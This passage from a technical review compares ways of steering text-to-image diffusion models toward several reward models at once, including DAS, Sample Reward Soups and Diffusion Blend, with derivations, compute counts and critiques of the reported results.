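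At w = 0.5, the aesthetic score's multiplier w/α is 100, the same as in the single-reward aesthetic test, where α was 0.01. At w = 1 it is 200, so the pure-aesthetic end of the front comes from a tilt twice as strong as the one Kim and colleagues chose when they tuned for that reward alone.

### Putting rewards on a common scale

CLIPScore is roughly between 0.2 and 0.4 here, so multiplying it by 20 brings it into the 4 to 8 range of the aesthetic scores. Without this factor, steering with equal weights would have favored the aesthetic reward almost exclusively.

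Other rewards need larger corrections. For single-reward steering, Kim and colleagues chose α = 0.01 for the aesthetic score and α = 0.0001 for PickScore. Keeping both strengths in one sum requires giving PickScore 100 times the weight of the aesthetic score, or about 0.99 against 0.01, with α near 0.0001. Weights like these no longer reflect how much a user cares about each reward, so a practical system would rescale the rewards first and then let the user choose the weights.

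The same problem appears in selection without gradients. Ba and colleagues measured a standard deviation of about 0.007 in HPS scores for one prompt. At α = 0.1, the value Singhal and colleagues used with ImageReward, log-weights from HPS would typically differ by 0.07. The ESS of four particles would be about 3.98, so adding HPS to the sum would hardly affect which particles survive.

Rescaling cannot fully solve this when a method uses both guidance and particles. A reward's influence on guidance depends on the size of its gradient, but its influence on selection depends on how much its scores differ between particles. A reward can have a steep gradient and still give all the particles similar scores. One constant per reward can equalise the gradients or the score spreads, but generally not both.

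Some criteria work better as exclusions. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reuses the DAS framework with the reward log(1 − g), where g is a classifier's output between 0 and 1. The potential is then a power of 1 − g, which falls to zero as g approaches 1, so a sample with g close enough to 1 is excluded whatever its other rewards are.

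### Rewards without gradients

The OCR and GenEval rewards from the merging experiments have no usable gradient. Feynman-Kac steering can use them directly if the base model moves the particles. DAS needs gradients, so Kim and colleagues train a surrogate, a small network that predicts the reward from CLIP's image features. After generating each batch of images, they compute the true rewards and train the surrogate on them before sampling the next batch.

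A test on JPEG file size used 4,096 scored images. Files averaged 116 kB for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 84 kB after DDPO fine-tuning and 71 kB with DAS, while CLIPScore was 0.26 in all three cases. But file size depends on broad properties such as plain backgrounds, and correct spelling may be much harder for a small network to predict.

A sum can also mix differentiable and non-differentiable rewards. The sampler can follow the gradients of the differentiable rewards and count all the rewards in the particle weights. The target remains the same because the ratio p/m corrects for the guidance. With few particles, however, the differentiable rewards tend to have more influence, because they push every particle at every step, while the others act only through selection, whose effect per round is limited to log N. If the aesthetics reward is differentiable and the legible-text reward is not, the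 images will probably be skewed towards aesthetics more than the user's reward weights imply.

### Errors in the early estimates

A particle dropped early cannot come back, so early scoring errors can do lasting harm. To measure this, Singhal and colleagues used guidance and four particles to steer a promptless generator towards particular ImageNet classes. Under the difference potential, the finished images had an average probability of 0.59 of belonging to the right class when the classifier judged the denoised estimate, and 0.88 when the classifier was trained on noisy images.

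A noise-aware version of each reward would approximate that reward's own log h_i. As the toy case showed, these terms do not add up to the log h of the combined reward, so the developer would have to train a new noise-aware version of the combined reward for every set of reward weights.

Another option avoids this. From each partial image, the sampler finishes several complete images, scores each with every reward, combines the scores and only then averages:

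log h_t(x_t) ≈ log( (1/M) Σ_j exp(r_w(x₀ʲ)/α) )

The same M finished images can be used with any reward weights, and the estimate accounts for how the rewards vary together. However, this takes a lot of computation, since M more images must be generated each time a particle is scored. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) reduces the computation with a multilevel estimator, which combines many rough samples that are quick to generate with a few accurate ones. In tests on three image collections, its accuracy was 14 to 38 percentage points higher than that of methods using point estimates.

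Different rewards also become informative at different points in sampling. A blurry early estimate may show whether the picture contains two dogs, but it cannot show whether a sign is spelled correctly. Early resampling therefore depends almost entirely on prompt agreement and can fill the population with copies of one layout, perhaps one with no room for the sign. DAS applies one tempering schedule to the whole sum. Each reward could instead have its own schedule, starting when its scores become informative. This would leave the final target unchanged as long as every schedule ended at 1.

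### The over-optimisation that remains

Kim and colleagues report little over-optimisation when they steer with one reward. Steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore raised that score from 0.220 to 0.256. Scores from two preference models not used in the steering also rose, HPSv2 from 0.284 to 0.303 and ImageReward from 0.41 to 1.06. One measure of diversity stayed at 46.0 and another fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.647. The two extra models are only a partly independent check, because all three reward models predict human preference and may make the same mistakes. The two-reward plot includes only the rewards used in the steering, so it cannot show whether the images at either end of the front are over-optimised.

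The KL penalty alone does not explain the restraint. At α = 0.01, a one-point gain in aesthetic score offsets a KL divergence of 100 from the base model, while selecting once among 16 particles can contribute at most 2.8. The sampler probably stops well short of its target, with limited search and tempering restricting the divergence much as a stronger penalty would. More computation or stronger guidance would bring the images closer to the target, but they would also reflect more of any flaws in the reward models. In a test with up to 128 particles, DAS still outperformed best-of-N and unguided particles on both PickScore and HPSv2.

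*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance* (2026) describes two further risks. It considers gradient guidance susceptible to reward hacking because the method differentiates the reward model directly, and it finds that particle methods tend to collapse onto the single particle with the highest expected reward. Collapse is a particular problem when rewards conflict, because the target then has several peaks. In the toy case, a collapsed population would show only one of the three images that a faithful sampler would return. On simple two-dimensional distributions, DAS covered all the peaks of the target, while fine-tuning missed some and plain guidance ended in regions of low reward. Covering the peaks with sixteen particles is much harder in the space of images.

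### What each new trade-off costs

A user who changes the reward weights has to run the sampler again. For each prompt, DAS with 16 particles and 100 steps evaluates the generator about 1,600 times, each time with a backward pass, and scores every reward about as often. Seven trade-offs therefore take about 11,200 generator evaluations. Feynman-Kac steering with four particles and five resampling steps needs only 400 generator evaluations and scores each reward 20 times. According to *Sample Reward Soups*, the number of reward queries needed to cover many trade-offs between black-box rewards grows exponentially with the number of rewards. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) avoids the repeated search by training the generator on the images that the search finds, which reduces the compute needed for sampling but fits the network's weights to one reward.

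## Reusing reward scores across trade-offs while steering

*Sample Reward Soups* (SRSoup; Yao et al., ICLR 2026) shares part of the steering search between trade-offs. It takes its name and idea from the rewarded soups of Rame and colleagues, but averages steering directions during sampling instead of network weights.

### Estimating a gradient from scored candidates

SRSoup needs only the rewards' scores, so it can use rewards such as OCR accuracy or file size. At each of the 50 denoising steps, the generator supplies a centre μ for the next noisy image and a noise size √β. The sampler then searches around that centre:

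1. Draw N random noises z_n and form the candidates x_n = μ + √β·z_n.
2. Estimate the finished image behind each candidate, decode it and score it.
3. Move the centre towards the candidates with high scores.

The aim is to raise F(μ), the average score f of candidates drawn around μ. The search gradient estimates the slope of F from the scores:

∇F(μ) ≈ (1/(βN)) Σ f(x_n)·(x_n − μ)

The step size is β, so the centre μ moves by the average of the displacements x_n − μ, each multiplied by its score. For example, if a single pixel has its centre at 0.30 and four candidates at 0.20, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.40 with scores −1, −1, 1 and 1, the centre moves by (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10)/4 = 0.075, to 0.375. The shifted centre becomes the next noisy image, with no fresh noise added.

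The estimate is crude in a real generator. Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressed code has 16,384 numbers, and the default is N = 30. If the reward is roughly linear around the centre, the estimated direction has a cosine of about √(30/16,384) = 0.04 with the true gradient. Most of each move is therefore random, but random movement barely affects the reward, so the score still climbs over many steps.

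Yao and colleagues rescale every reward by its mean and standard deviation. With step size β, the method then resembles gradient guidance at α = 1 on rewards measured in standard deviations. Unlike DAS, it has no particle weights to penalise departures from the base model, so only the step size limits over-optimisation.

### Borrowing gradients from single-reward runs

The weighted-sum version replaces f with Σ w_m f_m. A run for a mixed trade-off must then score every candidate with every reward at every step, and none of those scores can be reused for the next trade-off.

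The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients, as long as they are all taken at the same point. SRSoup uses this by steering one run per reward, scored only by that reward, alongside the mixed runs. At each early step, a mixed run computes its own centre μ and moves by the sum of the single-reward gradients, weighted by w, without drawing any candidates.

All runs start from the same noise, so their centres coincide at the first step and the reused gradient equals the one a weighted-sum run would have estimated. The runs then drift apart, and each gradient comes from a centre c_m that differs from μ, a problem that repeated merging shares. To slow the drift, the single-reward runs all use the same candidate noises z_n.

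Yao and colleagues also add a correction. They treat the candidates drawn around c_m as if they had come from around μ. The displacement x_n − μ is then (x_n − c_m) + (c_m − μ), and putting this into the search gradient gives

∇F_m(μ) ≈ ∇F_m(c_m) + f̄_m·(c_m − μ)/β

where f̄_m is the average score of the candidates in run m. If that run is scoring above average, the correction pulls the mixed run towards it, and if it is scoring below average, the correction pushes the mixed run away.

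The version of the paper submitted for review divides the correction by √β instead of β. This does not follow from the search gradient, and at a noise size of 0.1 it makes the correction ten times too small. A deeper problem is that the correction's size depends on where the reward's zero lies. If a reward gave every image the same positive score, the true gradient would be zero everywhere, yet the correction would still pull the mixed run towards c_m. If the rescaling uses the mean of the N candidates, f̄_m is exactly zero and the correction disappears. The paper does not specify which images the mean is taken over, and none of the experiments remove the correction to measure its effect.

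### How long the runs stay close enough

As sampling proceeds, the noise shrinks and the runs move further apart, so borrowed gradients become less reliable. SRSoup therefore borrows them only for the first K steps (20 by default). After that, each mixed run draws its own candidates and scores them with all the rewards.

To justify the switch, Yao and colleagues prove that samples from two runs are hard to tell apart when the runs' centres are close. If the centres are a distance ε apart, the total variation distance between two sets of N candidates is at most Nε/(2√β), where 0 means the sets are indistinguishable and 1 means they can always be told apart. With 30 candidates, the bound is informative only if ε is below √β/15. They also measured the overlap during steering for each number of the code separately, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and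 0 for distributions with no overlap. During the first 20 steps, more than half of the numbers had a coefficient above 0.4.

That threshold is low. A coefficient of 0.4 means the centres are 2.7 noise standard deviations apart in that one number, about 40 times the distance at which the bound stops being informative. Yao and colleagues argue that the overlap can be judged separately for each number because the noise is independent in each. But a reward model scores the whole image, and two distributions with a coefficient of 0.9 in each of 100 numbers have a joint coefficient of 0.00003.

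The same paper gives a better reason why sharing could work, based on a Taylor expansion. The argument requires only that each reward's gradient change slowly between c_m and μ, which is plausible early in sampling, when the estimated images are blurry and similar.

The ablations support this explanation. Replacing the shared gradients with unguided sampling for the first K steps made the front clearly worse, so the shared gradients do contain useful information. Sharing them for all 50 steps still gave a reasonable range of trade-offs. Sharing them for fewer steps improved the front, and at K = 20 it was close to the front from full weighted-sum steering. Raising N from 10 to 20 and 30 also helped, though the number of candidates needed varied with the prompt. With 20 candidates, steering for small file size worked for "snail" but failed for "hippopotamus", which improved with more candidates.

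### Counting the reward calls

Two rewards weighted in steps of 0.1 give 11 trade-offs. The two single-reward trade-offs each need 30 × 50 = 1,500 reward calls per prompt. The nine mixed ones each need 3,000, because two reward models score every candidate. In total, the weighted sum needs 30,000 reward calls per prompt.

With sharing, the first 20 steps need calls only for the two single-reward runs, or 2 × 30 × 20 = 1,200. The last 30 steps use the full procedure and need 30 × 30 × 2 × 10 = 18,000. The total is 19,200, a saving of 36%. In general, with M rewards and L trade-offs that either use one reward or mix all M, sharing saves NKM(L − M) of the NTM(L − M + 1) calls, where T is the number of steps. As L grows, the fraction saved approaches K/T, which is 40% for K = 20. The "up to 40%" that Yao and colleagues report comes from this limit.

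Decoding the candidates takes longer than scoring them. In the timings for aesthetics and compressibility with K = 20, decoding took 19.2 of 20.4 minutes per prompt and the reward models took 0.8. A weighted-sum run can decode a candidate once and give the image to both reward models, so reusing scores reduces the number of decoded images by less than it reduces the number of reward-model calls. The table gives both counts for N = 30, T = 50 and K = 20, with no calls for a reward whose weight is zero.

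| Rewards | Trade-offs | Calls, weighted sum | Calls, sharing | Calls saved | Decoded images, weighted sum | Decoded images, sharing | Images saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 15,000 | 10,200 | 32% | 9,000 | 6,600 | 27% |
| 2 | 11 | 30,000 | 19,200 | 36% | 16,500 | 11,100 | 33% |
| 2 | 101 | 300,000 | 181,200 | 40% | 151,500 | 92,100 | 39% |
| 3 | 13 | 49,500 | 31,500 | 36% | 19,500 | 13,500 | 31% |
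| 3 | 66 | 247,500 | 150,300 | 39% | 99,000 | 61,200 | 38% |

Sharing reduced the measured time by about as much as it reduced the number of decoded images. For six trade-offs, the weighted sum took 28.8 minutes per prompt and sharing took 21.1, or 27% less. For every value of K tested, the ratio of times matched the ratio of decoded images to within about one percentage point.

Even with sharing, the work grows linearly with the number of trade-offs, because each one is still scored separately in the last 30 steps. The conference slides for *Sample Reward Soups* describe guidance as depending on the number of rewards rather than the number of combinations, which is true only of the first K steps. Sharing saves nothing for a user who wants a single mixed image, because the two single-reward runs and the mixed run together need 3,000 calls, the same as weighted-sum steering, and decode 2,100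 images instead of 1,500. It starts to save calls with the next trade-off for the same prompt and starting noise, which needs 1,800 calls instead of 3,000 if the system has stored the early gradients.

*Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* might allow more reuse. It computes the expected future reward of a noisy image from samples of the pre-trained model. A sample's score on each reward does not depend on the reward weights, so a system could in principle store the scores separately and recombine them for each trade-off.

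### Steering with and without sharing

Yao and colleagues compared SRSoup with the weighted sum at similar numbers of reward calls, using six trade-offs for each pair of rewards. For SRSoup, they kept N at 30 and varied K from 50 down to 10, which took 3,000 to 12,600 calls per prompt. For the weighted sum, they used 6 to 26 candidates per step, which took 3,000 to 13,000 calls. To reach the same hypervolume, SRSoup needed 1.8 times fewer calls when aesthetics was paired with compressibility or PickScore, and 2.7 times fewer when it was paired with HPSv2.

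These savings exceed the 40% limit, which corresponds to a factor of only 1.67, because they come from a different setting. The ratios match 5,500/3,000 and 8,000/3,000, so they seem to compare weighted sums of 11 and 16 candidates per step with the smallest SRSoup budget, where K = 50 and the mixed runs never score their own candidates. They therefore apply to a tight budget, where both methods lose some quality. At K = 20, the setting that Yao and colleagues recommend, the saving stays below 40%.

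If this reading is right, the time savings are also smaller. The 3,000-call SRSoup runs took 9.2 to 9.7 minutes per prompt, and the weighted-sum runs they matched took 12.8, 14.4 and 15.7, so sharing scores was 1.4 to 1.6 times faster.

### Steering against soups of tuned experts

The main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compare SRSoup with soups of experts tuned with DDPO, AlignProp or the reinforcement-learning method TDPO. The experts were trained on 45 animal prompts or 750 prompts from a human-preference dataset, and all methods were tested on unseen prompts. SRSoup reached a better front than every soup on all three pairs of rewards. It also did so on aesthetics, HPSv2 and PickScore together, using 13 sets of weights. In this three-reward test, the TDPO soup produced images unrelated to the prompt when weighted towards aesthetics. The paper reports these results only as plots, without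 hypervolumes.

SRSoup also beat fine-tuning on weighted sums of rewards, soups of experts trained on preference pairs, and a model conditioned on target rewards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it beat a soup of Flow-GRPO experts for aesthetics and PickScore. On SDXL, steering improved both aesthetics and HPSv2 over the base model and gave a usable trade-off between them, but Yao and colleagues did not compare it with a soup on that model. None of the reported comparisons include DAS.

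The soups probably could have performed better. All three fine-tuning methods eventually collapsed on the animal prompts and generated meaningless images, so Yao and colleagues used checkpoints from before the collapse. For the aesthetic reward, these came from epoch 130 of 200 for DDPO, epoch 80 of 100 for TDPO and epoch 6 for AlignProp. Such experts score highly, but they are heavily tuned, and weight averaging should be weakest for heavily tuned models. Some were already damaged, such as the AlignProp compressibility expert, which had a CLIPScore of 0.184 against 0.259 for the base model. Averaging repaired much of this damage. The soup with 40% of the weight on aesthetics scored 0.265, while choosing between the experts at random with the same weights would average 0.209. A fairer test would have tried earlier checkpoints and plotted the best front.

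The comparison also gives SRSoup more compute at generation time. SRSoup took about 21 minutes on a 48 GB graphics card for six images, or 3.5 minutes each, while a soup needs one ordinary sampling run and no reward calls. Singhal and colleagues measured 2.4 seconds for an ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 image, though on different hardware. At that speed, a soup could produce more than 80 images in the time SRSoup needs for one, and keeping the best by the same weighted reward would probably narrow the gap. Training the soups also takes compute, but the developer does it only once, and a user with many prompts would soon save that much at generation time.

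### Scores outside the steered rewards

For each pair of rewards, Yao and colleagues checked the images with CLIPScore and one preference model, neither of which they had used to steer those images. The first reward in every pair is aesthetics. The table averages the results over the six trade-offs.

| Model | CLIPScore (with compressibility) | HPSv2 (with compressibility) | CLIPScore (with HPSv2) | PickScore (with HPSv2) | CLIPScore (with PickScore) | HPSv2 (with PickScore) |
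|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.2589 | 0.2731 | 0.2574 | 0.2190 | 0.2574 | 0.2787 |
| SRSoup | 0.2645 | 0.2572 | 0.2507 | 0.2239 | 0.2502 | 0.2820 |
| AlignProp soup | 0.2372 | 0.2519 | 0.2531 | 0.2179 | 0.2420 | 0.2761 |
| TDPO soup | 0.2486 | 0.2541 | 0.2273 | 0.2120 | 0.2209 | 0.2713 |
| DDPO soup | 0.2586 | 0.2606 | 0.2483 | 0.2192 | 0.2431 | 0.2776 |

SRSoup has the best average of the four methods in four of the six columns. But it falls below the base model on CLIPScore for both pairs that include a preference model, and on HPSv2 when steering for compressibility, where the DDPO soup keeps more of that score. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that SRSoup outperforms soups "without suffering from over-optimization" is therefore too strong.

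The drop is largest when all the weight is on aesthetics. CLIPScore then falls from 0.2574 to 0.2324 in one set of results and to 0.2238 in another, where the DDPO soup scores 0.2237. Both sets are for the same task, because the second reward has no weight in either, and each soup has the same score in both. SRSoup's two scores differ by 0.009, which suggests that random variation between runs is larger than many of the differences in the table. The tests include no human ratings or numerical measure of diversity, although Yao and colleagues judge by eye that SRSoup's images are more varied.

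Steering can also exploit rewards on newer generators. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) reports tests of gradient guidance on FLUX.1-dev. A reward for brightness in one region removed a welder from the picture, and a reward for blueness produced a flat blue image without the artist and candles in the base composition. Guidance with ImageReward led to output that violated a constraint in the prompt. Reward damping, a modified form of guidance, kept the subjects and still achieved high rewards. These tests used reward gradients instead of SRSoup's search gradients, and two of the rewards were deliberately simple.

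## Blending the denoising steps of tuned models

Diffusion Blend, the method of Cheng and colleagues, uses the reward models only during training, whereas steering needs them every time someone generates an image. The developer fine-tunes one expert per reward, as for a rewarded soup, but keeps the experts separate. At every denoising step, each expert makes its prediction from the same noisy image, and the sampler follows the weighted average of the predictions. A soup approximates this average when the experts' weights are close together. The user can change the reward weights for each image without further training.

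### From a tilted target to a weighted sum of drifts

The drift is the deterministic part of a denoising step, the move that the sampler makes before it adds fresh noise. For the base model it is

f(x_t) = −½β_t·x_t − β_t·∇log p_t(x_t)

where β_t is the rate at which the noising process adds noise at level t. A backward step of length δ subtracts δ·f from the noisy image and adds noise of variance β_t·δ.

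Suppose that fine-tuning on a reward r succeeds completely, so the expert's images follow the reward-tilted target p* for that reward. Adding noise to these images gives the density

p*_t(x_t) = (1/Z)·∫ p(x₀)·exp(r(x₀)/α)·q(x_t | x₀) dx₀

where q(x_t | x₀) is the probability density that noising the image x₀ produces x_t. By Bayes' rule, p(x₀)·q(x_t | x₀) equals p_t(x_t)·p(x₀ | x_t), and p_t(x_t) can then move outside the integral:

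p*_t(x_t) = (1/Z)·p_t(x_t)·E[exp(r(x₀)/α) | x_t]

Taking the logarithm and then the gradient removes Z. The expert's score is the base score plus

u_r(x_t) = ∇log E[exp(r(x₀)/α) | x_t]

Cheng and colleagues call u_r the control term. It is the correction ∇log h_t from earlier sections, and the expert's drift is f_r = f − β_t·u_r.

For the combined reward r_w, the sampler needs f − β_t·u_w, but no network predicts u_w, and the experts' control terms do not add up to it exactly. Cheng and colleagues therefore swap the expectation and the exponential, replacing E[exp(r/α)] with exp(E[r]/α). The logarithm then cancels the exponential:

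u_r(x_t) ≈ ∇E[r(x₀) | x_t]/α

Expected rewards add up, so under this approximation u_w = Σ w_i u_i. Because the reward weights sum to one, the base drift can go inside the sum:

f_w = f − β_t·u_w ≈ Σ w_i·(f − β_t·u_i) = Σ w_i f_i

The sampler then works as follows:

1. Start from pure noise.
2. Run every expert on the current noisy image with the same prompt.
3. Average the experts' drifts, using the reward weights.
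4. Take one ordinary denoising step with the averaged drift.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the image is finished.

With two experts, each step needs two network evaluations, so sampling takes about twice as long as with the base model.

### When the error grows

The experts carry the exact control terms for their own rewards, at least in theory, so part of the error from the swap cancels. What remains comes from the difference between Σ w_i·log h_i, which the blend follows, and log h_w, which it should follow. For two rewards and a weak tilt, the variance expansion from the section on steering gives

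Σ w_i·log h_i − log h_w ≈ w₁w₂·Var(r₁ − r₂ | x_t)/(2α²)

The error in the drift is β_t times the gradient of this gap. The gap is zero if one reward has all the weight, or if the two rewards differ only by a constant. It also shrinks to zero toward the end of denoising, because x_t then nearly determines the finished image. Halving α doubles the leading term of the correction but quadruples the gap, so the relative error grows as the tilt gets stronger.

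Hölder's inequality shows that the gap is never negative, at any α. The blend therefore overvalues noisy images that could still turn out well on either reward but not on both. The toy case with images A, B and C shows this at equal reward weights and α = 0.5. Suppose one noisy image becomes A or B with equal probability, and another always becomes C, the compromise. Their exact potentials for the summed reward are 7.4 and 11.0, so the sampler should favour the second. The blend instead uses the geometric mean of the two experts' potentials. For the first image, each expert's potential is (54.6 + 1)/2 = 27.8, so the geometric mean is also 27.8. For the second, the blend gives the exact 11.0. It therefore favours the first image by a factor of 2.5, even though that image will end up good on only one reward. At α = 5, the blend's values are 1.25 and 1.27, compared with the exact 1.22 and 1.27,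 so it ranks the two images correctly.

Cheng and colleagues bound the swap error for a single reward by the product of two terms, plus a third term. The first term is the sensitivity of the reward's unpredictable part to changes in x_t, and the second is the relative spread of exp(r/α) among the possible finished images. The third measures how much the distribution of the reward changes shape as x_t changes, beyond a simple shift up or down. All three get small when the reward is predictable from the noisy image. The second and third grow when α becomes very small, and Cheng and colleagues warn that the method might then fail.

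Their experiments with two rewards all use α = 0.1, so a difference of 0.5 in reward multiplies an image's probability by e⁵, or about 148. This tilt is much too strong for the approximation to be safe, so the case for the blend rests mainly on its measured results.

### Picking one adapter at random at each step

A version that needs less compute runs only one expert at each denoising step. It draws that expert at random, with probabilities equal to the reward weights, and uses its drift. Switching between experts is quick because they are LoRA adapters on a shared base model.

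The coin toss in the straight-line baseline draws one expert for the whole image. Drawing again at every step gives the same distribution as the full blend in the limit of infinitely short steps. Cheng and colleagues prove this with Itô's formula, which describes how averages evolve in a random process. For any smooth function ψ of the noisy image X,

d/dt E[ψ(X)] = E[∇ψ(X)·(drift) + ½σ_t²·∇²ψ(X)]

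where σ_t is the size of the noise and ∇²ψ is the sum of the second derivatives of ψ. The drift enters linearly, and the random draw is independent of the current image. Averaging over the draw therefore replaces the chosen drift with Σ w_i f_i, exactly as in the full blend. Both processes obey the same equation for the probability density, and that equation has a single solution if the drifts are Lipschitz continuous (their slopes are bounded). The distributions match at every noise level, although the same starting noise can lead to different pictures.

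Samplers take a limited number of steps, so the draws do not average out completely. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two experts' drifts stay constant and would take an image to points a distance D apart. With equal weights and N steps, the random choices give the endpoint a standard deviation of D/(2√N), which is 7% of D with 50 steps and 25% with four. With four steps, one image in eight would also use the same expert throughout. The variant should therefore suit samplers with many steps much better than fast generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo.

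### Adjusting the KL strength

The same approximation lets the user change the KL strength of a single expert. If the expert trained with strength α, the drift for strength α/λ is approximately

f_{α/λ} ≈ (1 − λ)·f + λ·f_r

Setting λ = 0 gives the base model, which acts here as an expert with zero reward, and λ = 1 gives the expert. Values above 1 extrapolate beyond the expert, as if it had been trained with a weaker KL penalty. For a weak tilt, the blend's potential minus the exact one is λ(1 − λ)·Var(r | x_t)/(2α²). This difference becomes negative above λ = 1, so the blend assigns too low a potential to noisy images whose final reward is still uncertain.

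Cheng and colleagues tested this with an expert tuned on ImageReward at α = 0.1 and values of λ up to 2. They report that the average reward closely followed that of models retrained at each strength. With λ above 1, the blend sometimes got an object's colour right where the retrained model had got it wrong. They measured success with ImageReward alone, so the test can't show when a larger λ starts to over-optimise.

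Scaling a LoRA adapter, as Clark and colleagues did, gives similar control with one network evaluation per step instead of two. The random-adapter trick can't reduce the computation when λ exceeds 1, because 1 − λ is then negative and can't be a probability.

### A head-to-head test on Stable Diffusion 1.5

The main experiment pairs ImageReward, used to measure prompt agreement, with VILA, an aesthetic score. Cheng and colleagues rescaled VILA from a 0 to 1 range to a −2 to 2 range to give it about as much influence as ImageReward. They trained each expert with DPOK, a reinforcement-learning method with a KL penalty, on only 25 prompts from the colour category of DrawBench, a public prompt set. Typical prompts describe an orange sandwich, or a red apple and a purple backpack. The researchers chose the small set because training converges reliably on it, and the theory assumes convergence.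 Each run needed about 96,000 generated images. They tested on 1,000 new combinations of colours and objects.

The comparison includes weighted-sum fine-tuning, soups of the same experts that the blends use, and two methods that steer the untuned base model. The first, CoDe, splits the denoising into blocks, generates 20 candidates for each block and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, so it needs no gradients. The second, reward-gradient guidance, uses a tempering schedule like that of DAS, but no particles. Cheng and colleagues scaled the rewards' gradients to the same length before weighting them, so a reward with steep gradients could not dominate.

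Each pair in the table gives the average ImageReward and VILA scores, and w is the weight on ImageReward. The coin-toss row and the hypervolumes are calculated from the published scores. Each hypervolume covers the five settings and uses (−0.25, −0.20) as its reference point.

| Method | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | w = 1 | Hypervolume | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
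| Base model | (−0.22, −0.14) | (−0.22, −0.14) | (−0.22, −0.14) | (−0.22, −0.14) | (−0.22, −0.14) | 0.00 | 5.46 |
| Weighted-sum fine-tuning | (−0.19, 0.47) | (0.24, 0.38) | (0.34, 0.14) | (0.43, −0.11) | (0.41, −0.17) | 0.33 | 5.46 |
| Full blend | (−0.19, 0.47) | (0.05, 0.38) | (0.27, 0.21) | (0.36, −0.01) | (0.41, −0.17) | 0.29 | 11.11 |
| Random-adapter blend | (−0.19, 0.47) | (0.07, 0.36) | (0.31, 0.14) | (0.37, −0.04) | (0.41, −0.17) | 0.28 | 5.64 |
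| Coin toss between experts | (−0.19, 0.47) | (−0.07, 0.34) | (0.11, 0.15) | (0.29, −0.04) | (0.41, −0.17) | 0.20 | 5.46 |
| Soup | (−0.19, 0.47) | (−0.20, 0.23) | (−0.12, −0.04) | (0.21, −0.14) | (0.41, −0.17) | 0.08 | 5.46 |
| CoDe | (−0.02, 0.01) | (0.16, 0.00) | (0.30, −0.04) | (0.41, −0.10) | (0.40, −0.15) | 0.12 | 185.26 |
| Reward-gradient guidance | (−0.16, 0.42) | (−0.25, 0.32) | (−0.08, 0.14) | (0.21, −0.04) | (0.34, −0.18) | 0.13 | 121.58 |

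The full blend beats the coin toss on both rewards at all three mixed settings. At equal weights, the margins are 0.16 and 0.06. The random-adapter blend is also above the straight line, and it takes only 3% longer than the base model. Its hypervolume nearly matches the full blend's, so finite step sizes did little harm in this test.

Weighted-sum fine-tuning still covers the trade-offs best. At w = 0.2 it scores 0.24 on ImageReward, compared with 0.05 for the full blend, and both reach 0.38 on VILA. At equal weights the two have the same combined reward, 0.24. In the abstract on the conference website, Cheng and colleagues say that the blends match or exceed individually tuned models. In the published table, the full blend matches them at equal weights but is behind at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8. Weighted-sum fine-tuning may not be the upper limit on performance that Cheng and colleagues take it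 to be. The model trained with 80% of the weight on ImageReward beats the pure ImageReward expert on both rewards, so the expert had not reached its best.

Cheng and colleagues also compare the methods at equal weights by their gain in combined reward over the base model. They say the full blend's gain is 1.95 times CoDe's and 1.33 times that of guidance, but these two figures seem to be swapped. In their table, the blend gains 0.42, CoDe 0.31 and guidance 0.21, so the ratios are 1.4 for CoDe and 2.0 for guidance. The soup gains 0.10, and the coin toss gains 0.31, the same as CoDe.

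For a user who mainly cares about prompt agreement, CoDe does better than its hypervolume suggests. At w = 0.8 its combined reward is 0.31, slightly higher than the 0.29 of both blends. But it hardly improves aesthetics. With all the weight on VILA, it reaches only 0.01, while the VILA expert reaches 0.47. One would expect this if the base model seldom produces pictures with high VILA scores among 20 candidates. CoDe also takes about 17 times as long as the full blend. In that time, a user could generate 16 blended images and keep the best, which would probably remove CoDe's lead at w = 0.8.

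Guidance does well on VILA alone but poorly on mixtures. At w = 0.2, its ImageReward score is below the base model's. Normalising the gradients may contribute to this, because a reward then gets the same push whether it has a lot of room to improve or almost none. The comparison did not include DAS.

All these scores come from the reward models that the methods optimised. Cheng and colleagues did not use a separate preference model, measure diversity or ask people to rate the images, although they judged by eye that the blends' images were better than those of the other baselines. A higher front could therefore be partly due to over-optimisation. The narrow training set is a smaller worry. At equal weights, the full blend gained 0.49 on ImageReward on both the training prompts and the new ones, though its VILA gain fell from 0.50 to 0.35. But the new prompts closely resemble the training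 prompts, so the test doesn't show what happens with portraits, long descriptions or requests for text.

### Why the soup falls below the line

The soup does much worse here than in the experiments of Rame and colleagues or Prabhudesai and colleagues. At w = 0.2, the VILA expert alone beats it on both rewards, and at w = 0.5 the coin toss does. The blends use the same experts, so the loss must come from averaging their weights.

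One possibility is that linear mode connectivity really does fail because the experts are too far apart to average. Another is the LoRA problem from earlier sections. Cheng and colleagues say they average the parameters of the image network but do not specify how they combine the adapters. If they averaged the A and B matrices separately, then, ignoring cross terms, an adapter with weight 0.5 would act at 25% of its strength and one with weight 0.8 at 64%.

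The scores fit this second explanation surprisingly well. In the table, the soup keeps 16% of each expert's gain over the base model at weight 0.5, and 61% to 68% at weight 0.8. In the tests on GenEval prompts and on compressibility, described below, it keeps 24% to 29% and 63% to 70% at the same weights. This is suggestive but not proof, because rewards need not change in proportion to adapter strength. If the explanation is right, a soup that averages the products BA would be a much stronger baseline, and the blends' lead over soups would shrink, though their lead over the coin toss would not change.

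### Conflicting rewards

To test rewards that strongly oppose each other, Cheng and colleagues combined the VILA expert with one tuned to produce small JPEG files. The compressibility reward has no gradient, so they left out guidance. The table gives both rewards, and w is now the weight on compressibility.

| Weight on compressibility | Full blend | Soup | CoDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.52, 0.40) | (0.11, 0.28) | (0.04, 0.02) |
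| 0.5 | (1.00, 0.18) | (0.30, 0.02) | (0.22, 0.03) |
| 0.8 | (1.35, −0.18) | (0.93, −0.13) | (0.37, −0.01) |

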